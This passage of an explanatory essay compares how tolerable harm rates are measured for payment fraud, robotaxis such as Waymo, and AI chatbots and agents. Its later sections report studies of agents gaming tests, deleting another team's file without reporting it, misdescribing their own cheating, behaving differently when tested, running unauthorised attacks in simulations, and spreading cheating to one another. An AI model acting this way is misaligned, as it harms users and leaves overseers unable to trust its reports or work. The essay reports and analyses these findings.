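People who misuse a product respond to precautions, so past harm predicts future harm less reliably than it does for accidents on icy roads. Britain introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made stolen cards harder to use in shops. Fraud on payments made without the physical card then rose from about £151 million in 2004 to about £328 million in 2008. Online shopping was also growing, so criminals' change of method explains only part of the rise.

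Methods of misuse also spread. Within thirteen months of the Nice attack, other attackers drove vehicles into people in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it applies only if later uses resemble earlier ones. If a company records 3 million uses of a product and no misuse, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in a million for the misuse rate. If one person then publicises a harmful use and people copy it in 100 of the next million uses, the rate is a hundred times that limit.

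A more powerful tool can increase harm even if the number of people who want to cause harm stays the same. Most products become more powerful slowly, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model can do things that earlier misuse figures don't cover.

Quarterly checks on fraud rates partly solve this problem for payments, because a provider whose weaknesses attackers have discovered loses its exemption within months. Waiting two quarters for the evidence is acceptable when the losses can be refunded.

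### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

Deliberate misuse of AI is separate from the mistakes an AI system makes for a user who means no harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian campaign, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that this campaign also released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia about cutting off water to La Paz, and that the Bolivian government had to deny the recording.

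The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the articles OpenAI found ran from July 2025 to October 2026. The campaign had therefore been publishing for about fifteen months when the company exposed it.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. Few rise above 2, but it gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings measure severity, not how often misuse occurs. A misuse rate would be hard to calculate because OpenAI can't count the campaigns it missed, and it is not obvious what to divide by. The number of accounts would be a poor choice, because OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets reached more people than networks of fake social media accounts did.

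It is also unclear how much of the harm is due to AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said that this helped get them caught. He thought AI mattered more to the Iranians, whose articles read well enough for real outlets to publish.

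Banned users can come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and that was active again, now also using other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, so even a perfect count at one company would miss part of it.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so it officially tolerates no Russian influence campaigns. The actual rate depends on how many its investigators miss. Nobody chose that rate, and nobody outside the company can estimate it.

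### Novices in a biology laboratory

Because a single successful biological attack could kill many people, researchers measure how much AI helps a beginner rather than waiting to count attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

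Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. After the trial, the researchers therefore pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

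Nobody in the trial meant any harm, so it did not measure misuse. The risk of misuse depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do, and the trial gives evidence only about the second. It also had no threshold set in advance for how much help would be too much, so readers can call a factor of 1.4 reassuring or alarming. The models it tested were from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

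### Waiting for better filters

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers. These are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

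That standard implies that some misuse is tolerated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive writes that nobody can reduce risks to zero, but that the right choices can make them very small (Amodei, 2026). He does not say how small, and the company gave no figure with the announcement. The standard also appears to be stricter for more capable models, since the pause covers new models while older ones stay on sale. HSE's framework similarly requires a company to spend more on safety when the danger is greater.

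A stricter filter misses fewer harmful conversations but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 10 in every million conversations have a seriously harmful purpose, and a filter stops 9 of them while wrongly blocking 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, or about 1,000. A stricter setting might stop the tenth but block 1 in 100 harmless conversations, or about 10,000. The online shop faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to check a customer's identity, but it can measure both lost sales and fraud in euros, while Anthropic has to compare a biologist's blocked question with a small chance of an attack.

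A bank that exceeds its fraud limit for two quarters has to restore the identity checks, whereas Anthropic set its own standard and will decide when its classifiers meet it. The company has given outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, access to its models similar to what employees have. These evaluators could check Anthropic's judgement, but the public cannot check it without a published figure.

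## Self-driving cars and the comparison with human drivers

Self-driving cars are easier to judge than Anthropic's misuse filters because police have long kept records of how often people crash on the same streets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its cars' mileage and crashes, and compares the crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

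One argument is that self-driving cars are acceptable once they do less harm than the human drivers they replace. The human death rate then serves as the threshold, so nobody has to choose a tolerable number of deaths. The argument assumes that society tolerates the human rate, that researchers can compare the two rates on similar roads and for similar crashes, that reducing total deaths is what matters, and that nobody becomes worse off without consent.

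The assumption that Americans tolerate the current rate of road deaths looks weak, since no American body ever approved 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human driver far too low a bar. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

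A defender of the argument doesn't need to claim that people tolerate the harm human drivers cause. If the alternative to a robotaxi is a taxi with a human driver, the rate of harm from human drivers matters because it is what would happen otherwise, whether or not anyone approves of it. This reply is good as long as the alternative stays the same, but it fails for a passenger who would have taken a bus, and it weakens as ordinary cars get safer.

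### Which driver to beat

The average driver is the easiest benchmark, because police reports and mileage surveys already supply the rate. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A self-driving car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Leaving out the 30 percent of road deaths that involve a driver over the alcohol limit, while still counting the miles those drivers drove, would lower the 2025 rate from 1.10 to about 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles.

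Britain chose a stricter benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. Similar words appear in the British law on careless driving, where a court decides whether one driver fell short on one occasion. There is no known crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully. The government began gathering evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

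French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent system already in service, so a new metro line can do worse on one hazard if it does better on others. France has applied a version of the rule to automated road transport.

The result of applying GAMAB to robotaxis depends on what counts as equivalent. If the equivalent is a human-driven taxi, GAMAB comes close to the average-driver test. If it is the best existing robotaxi, a newcomer would have to match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That standard would tighten as the leading company improved, and it could keep out a car twice as safe as a human driver because a rival's car is five times as safe.

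The European Commission went further in a note to its 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles, suggesting an indicative criterion of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation. It based this on existing crash data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the criterion is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, close to Norway's road death rate in 2024. It doesn't bind manufacturers, who set their own criteria and defend them to the approval authority.

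### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that matching the average driver would not satisfy many people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) showed 499 people in China different levels of traffic risk, for either human-driven or self-driving cars, and asked whether each level was acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be accepted by the same share of respondents. Half wanted a risk about one-hundredth of today's.

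Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and also found that participants demanded extremely high levels of safety from self-driving cars. They give two reasons: people distrust algorithms more than they distrust other people, and most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. Some of these drivers overestimate their own driving, but a sober and careful driver who thinks this may be right.

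Like the League of Women Voters members in 1978, these respondents gave up nothing by demanding more safety. Most had never ridden in a driverless car. In early 2025, about six in ten American drivers still told the motoring organisation AAA that they were afraid to ride in one.

### The miles needed to prove it

In a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower with 95 percent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The table applies the same calculation to the other standards,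 using American road deaths as the base for Liu and colleagues' results.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US roads in 2025, without deaths in drunk-driving crashes | 0.77 | 390 million |
| European Commission's indicative figure, at 30 mph | 0.33 | 900 million |
| Four to five times as safe as US roads in 2025 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 1.1 to 1.4 billion |
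| A hundred times as safe as US roads in 2025 | 0.011 | 27 billion |

A self-driving fleet needs the fewest miles to demonstrate its safety if no one dies, because each death increases the distance required. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet that was actually 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate it.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the first row, and had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck them. Neither crash looks like Waymo's fault, but the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which someone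 else hit them.

A fair test therefore counts every fatal crash a vehicle is involved in. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is double the national death rate partly because a two-car crash counts for both cars. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been involved in about six. If it was involved in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about 6 percent of the time. If it was involved in three, the figure is about 15 percent. Either result is encouraging but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

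### What the crash records show

Less severe crashes are common enough to give firm results. The table shows the two main comparisons, which both exclude freeways. Expected crashes are the number human drivers would have had over the same miles. The intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated from its crash counts, with no allowance for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes counted | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
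|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24: serious enough to report to police | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24: non-fatal injury | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026: any injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026: airbag deployed | 271 million | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026: serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

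The serious-injury row is the least reliable, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that count when it cannot get the police report in time.

Waymo's advantage is greatest in crashes that a careful driver could prevent. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. The advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. It had 88 of these instead of 169, and the Waymo was usually the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into Waymos 40 percent less often, though the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference.

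Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to federal regulators, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human injury figures to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures unchanged and instead read the company reports, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22 percent of the reported crashes involving all companies' cars combined.

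The comparison also depends on which streets the human benchmark covers. In Phoenix, human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 1.95 in Waymo's benchmark, and the correction for unreported crashes explains the whole gap. In San Francisco the figures are 1.27 and 6.71, a gap far too large for that correction to explain. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland and quieter suburbs. Waymo's method is closer to comparing like with like, but it produces the company's most favorable result, a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. On the IIHS figures the reduction in San Francisco is about 76 percent, based on only five Waymo crashes.

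Driverless cars are safer partly because they often carry no one who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymos in the reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. The estimate concerns the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they do have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

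Waymo's cars have far fewer injury claims than human drivers, even when the comparison is limited to newer cars. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

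These results apply to Waymo, not to self-driving cars in general. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared self-driving cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that driverless Waymos crashed at a lower rate, while cars from Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, crashed at a higher one. The samples were too small to settle the question. Most other companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and a company with a poor record has little reason to start publishing. In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics that Tesla publishes about its driver-assistance system (*Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, Claims Journal, 2026).

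The companies also write the crash reports that independent researchers use. Jang used a language model to work out from these reports which car had hit the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7, apparently because it followed the company's description of the crash.

### Harms that a death count leaves out

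On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and one had tried to pass police officers holding back traffic on another freeway. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time in 2026 that it had halted them in California.

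If only the number of deaths mattered, the department should have asked whether Waymos kill more people on freeways than human drivers do. It could not have found out, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. Road workers could reasonably object to waiting for the statistics, because the evidence would be deaths among road workers. Near misses give evidence of danger before anyone is killed, just as aircraft engineers can calculate the failure rates of components without waiting for crashes.

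Self-driving cars' failures are also less independent than human mistakes, because every car in a fleet may have the same software fault, whereas a drunk driver endangers only the people near one car. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A single update can correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but only if the update works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo had reported no collisions.

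Cities also complain about harms that crash rates don't include. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the city's complaints, which include traffic jams on the Fourth of July and cars that malfunctioned during a power cut. A stalled car can block an ambulance, so these harms can matter even to someone who only wants to minimise deaths and would otherwise accept traffic jams.

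### Who is made worse off

Replacing human drivers changes who dies as well as how many. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, and automated cars would kill 20, of whom 15 would have survived under human driving because the machines make different mistakes. The change saves 95 people and kills 15 others. Nobody asked those 15 whether they accepted the risk, and most of them may never have ridden in a robotaxi.

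The best reply is that nobody can know beforehand who the 15 will be, so each person's risk falls. This meets Fischhoff's test that a technology should benefit every member of society, if the risk falls for each group. It seems to fall for people outside the car, since Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues had too few crashes in their data to check this. They counted three with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

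People may still object to the way self-driving cars are introduced. In August 2023 a California state commission let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid service in San Francisco over the city's objections. Two months later a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's permits and said that the company had withheld part of the video. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024. Rayner and Cantor would have expected the concealment to damage the company more than its crash rate did. Britain has settled who pays for injuries with a 2018 law, under which the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer.

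### What cities and passengers have allowed

Waymo's ridership may be consistent with the level of safety people ask for in surveys. Waymo was giving about 500,000 rides a week in the spring of 2026, according to techyes, and it operates in 15 American cities. On injury crashes, it is already about five and a half times as safe as its human benchmark, slightly better than the level Liu's respondents called tolerable. But its passengers chose to ride, so they don't represent everyone who shares the street with its cars.

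No American regulator has set a legal limit based on the comparison with human drivers. Federal officials are writing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). They have also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. California's new rules let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and let emergency officials order a fleet to clear an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Waymo decides for itself when new software is safe enough to release, using an internal safety case, and says its published crash comparisons are not meant to settle that question.

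Kalra and David Groves, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared introducing self-driving cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting led to more deaths in nearly all of these futures, and in some the difference was more than half a million over several decades. Much of the difference arose because cars in wide use would travel more miles and improve faster, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* explains. The model's weak point is public reaction, because a bad crash can end a programme, as happened at Cruise.

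Waiting still does little harm at today's scale. In early 2026 Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week and estimated that it prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. Average American drivers would kill about two people in a year of driving at that rate. The half-million figure depends on self-driving cars replacing a large share of all driving, including on freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to show that its cars are safer than people.

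## The failure rate of a chatbot or AI agent

Waymo can calculate an injury crash rate by dividing crashes by miles driven because people mostly agree on what an injury crash is. A chatbot may answer questions about tax law, poetry and chest pain, so measuring its failure rate requires deciding what counts as a failure and what to divide the failures by.

The choice of unit matters as much here as it does for road deaths. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the errors are independent. A conversation with 50 answers has about a 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, and someone who reads 500 answers a month has about a 39 percent chance of getting one that month. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.9 percent of its answers are free of serious errors, while a critic could truthfully say that about two in five people who read 500 answers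 a month get a serious error in a given month.

Chatbot errors probably cluster in certain conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations, so a failure rate per answer measured in short chats would understate the risk to the people who talk to it most.

AI agents carry out multi-step jobs, such as repairing software, with little supervision. Evaluators usually score them by the task, but a task can be anything from renaming a file to running a company's payroll.

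### A million people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages with such signs is lower, at 0.05 percent, even though that count also includes implicit signs. OpenAI did not give its number of users there, but Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week, so 0.15 percent is at least 1.2 million people.

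The 1.2 million are people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To estimate how many were harmed, a researcher would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly, how often a bad reply changed what the person did, and what the person would have done without a chatbot. CDC had a similar problem with RotaShield, since some infants develop bowel obstructions without any vaccine, but it could estimate how many.

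OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of undesirable replies in these conversations by about 65 percent, but it did not give the rate itself. The rate could have dropped from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, for example, or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply, the first drop would leave 42,000 people a week with a bad one and the second would leave 420.

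OpenAI did publish a score from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model gave an acceptable reply in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent. But we can't use the remaining 9 percent to estimate failures among 1.2 million people, because OpenAI picked conversations likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

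### Failure by whose judgement

Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. When experts disagree about roughly a quarter of the replies, a failure rate of 9 percent depends a good deal on whose standard the evaluator uses. Here, OpenAI wrote the standard with advice from clinicians, and software applied it to the test conversations.

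Users are not reliable judges either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. This is based on one AI safety organisation's experience rather than measurement, but if it is right, a company that counted complaints would miss many failures.

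Asking an AI system about its own behaviour does not help much in measuring how often it fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five took prohibited shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called this behaviour wrong less than half the time when the testers asked them about it afterwards.

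*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can automatically record when an agent uses one. Most other tests rely on people or AI models to spot cheating, and Efroni notes that both can be unreliable. Planting loopholes avoids relying on their judgement, but the count covers only those loopholes.

### How often agents cheat

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The agent satisfies the check on a task without doing what the user wanted, for example by altering the test its code is supposed to pass. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, several of them from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,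 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but differences between neighbouring rows are less certain, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

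An average over scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each. A customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see far more cheating from the first model. Gray Swan's staff wrote the scenarios, so the scores do not measure how often customers' agents meet such situations, or how much damage the cheating would do. The company pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

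An AI agent's failure rate depends on the setting as well as the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low cheating rate on easy tasks is weak evidence about difficult ones.

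Reports from ordinary use, like the vaccine reports that first raised the alarm about RotaShield, can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts, including 622 destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 121 of the incidents severe and nearly four-fifths negligible or minor. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed without incident.

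### Medicine and law, with and without a human baseline

Chatbots' errors in professional advice are easier to interpret when researchers also measure how people do without AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Three chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

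The chatbots thus failed about 5 percent of the time, while the people using them failed at least 65 percent of the time. The chatbots were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the right details from patients. But a regulator who had seen only the chatbots' failure rate would have expected a benefit that the trial did not find.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information, or cited sources that did not support their answers, for between 17 and 33 percent of questions. The study did not have lawyers answer the same questions, so it could not show whether the tools were worse than a hurried junior lawyer. The products have also changed since then.

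### When the test differs from the use

Engineers understand crash forces well enough to expect that a car that protects its occupants at 100 kilometres an hour will also protect them at lower speeds. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that nobody has a comparable theory of why AI models answer as they do, so a good score on one set of questions guarantees little about performance on others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, notes that the European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies on such tests in several key provisions.

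Models may also behave differently during a test because they recognise it as one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own safety assessment and says it may be more common than the company believes.

Defenders of measured rates can answer that tests matter less for AI than for other products, because companies can log every use. A chatbot's logs include near misses, which police never hear about when they happen on the road. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly supports this. In 25 of its incidents, an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, but none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

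Finding rare failures in billions of records is still difficult. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a harmful answer, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Counting the flags would give a failure rate of about 1 percent, a hundred times too high. Reviewers can correct for this by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but they would have to read more than a hundred, on average, to find one harmful answer, and they would never see the 10 that the detector missed. Government evaluators have the same difficulty. AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, and the US standards agency, NIST, warns that its own review of agents' records may have missed cases.

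Logs also end when the conversation does, so they may show that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice but not whether the user followed it. The company owns the logs, so outsiders usually see only the rates it chooses to publish.

### Where the "5 to 20 percent" comes from

Small changes in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for statistical certificates for AI, that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent" after minor changes. They cite an experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, including Perl, that measured something narrower.

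Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from a safety test and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the best and worst safety scores among the 20 versions differed by at least 5 percentage points, equivalent to 8 of the 160 requests. The largest gap was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B.

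Those models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, not the leading ones, and most are now well out of date. The gap also doesn't measure the chance that a rewording changes an answer. It could understate how often answers change, because the score would stay the same if a new wording turned ten refusals into harmful answers and ten harmful answers into refusals. It could also overstate the effect of a typical rewording, because it compares the two most extreme results out of 20. The experiment shows that one score from one wording is unreliable, but it doesn't supply a failure rate for today's chatbots.

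A failure rate measured in real use largely avoids this problem, since the logs contain the wordings people actually choose. The problem remains for deliberate misuse, where users try many wordings until one works.

### Each new model restarts the record

A drug's molecule stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so reports from twenty years ago still count as evidence about it. Evidence about an AI model doesn't carry over in the same way to its successor, which can be better or worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a change in the other direction. In simulations with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

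The danger can grow even if the failure rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm.

Popular products can rebuild their record quickly, which is the best argument for continuous monitoring. If 800 million people each sent ten messages a week, ChatGPT would handle 3 million messages in about four minutes, enough to put the failure rate below 1 in a million if none of the answers failed. Waymo's cars needed years to build their record.

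But this works only for failures that someone can recognise at once. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, the consequences may take months to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice. Similarly, the brain infections from natalizumab mostly appeared after two years of treatment.

### One fault in every copy

Copies of an AI model share the same faults, as the cars in a robotaxi fleet do, but millions of people may be using the copies at once. If the model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that such errors can spread silently through a whole system. The average failure rate could be very low even if nearly every user with one illness got a wrong answer.

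Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still did. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

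In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that tested its agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often a team fails. The company also could not rely on the rule of three, because 256 agents that influence one another are not 256 independent trials.

As with robotaxis, one update can also correct every copy of a model, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can make the change within hours. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports, for example, that OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently.

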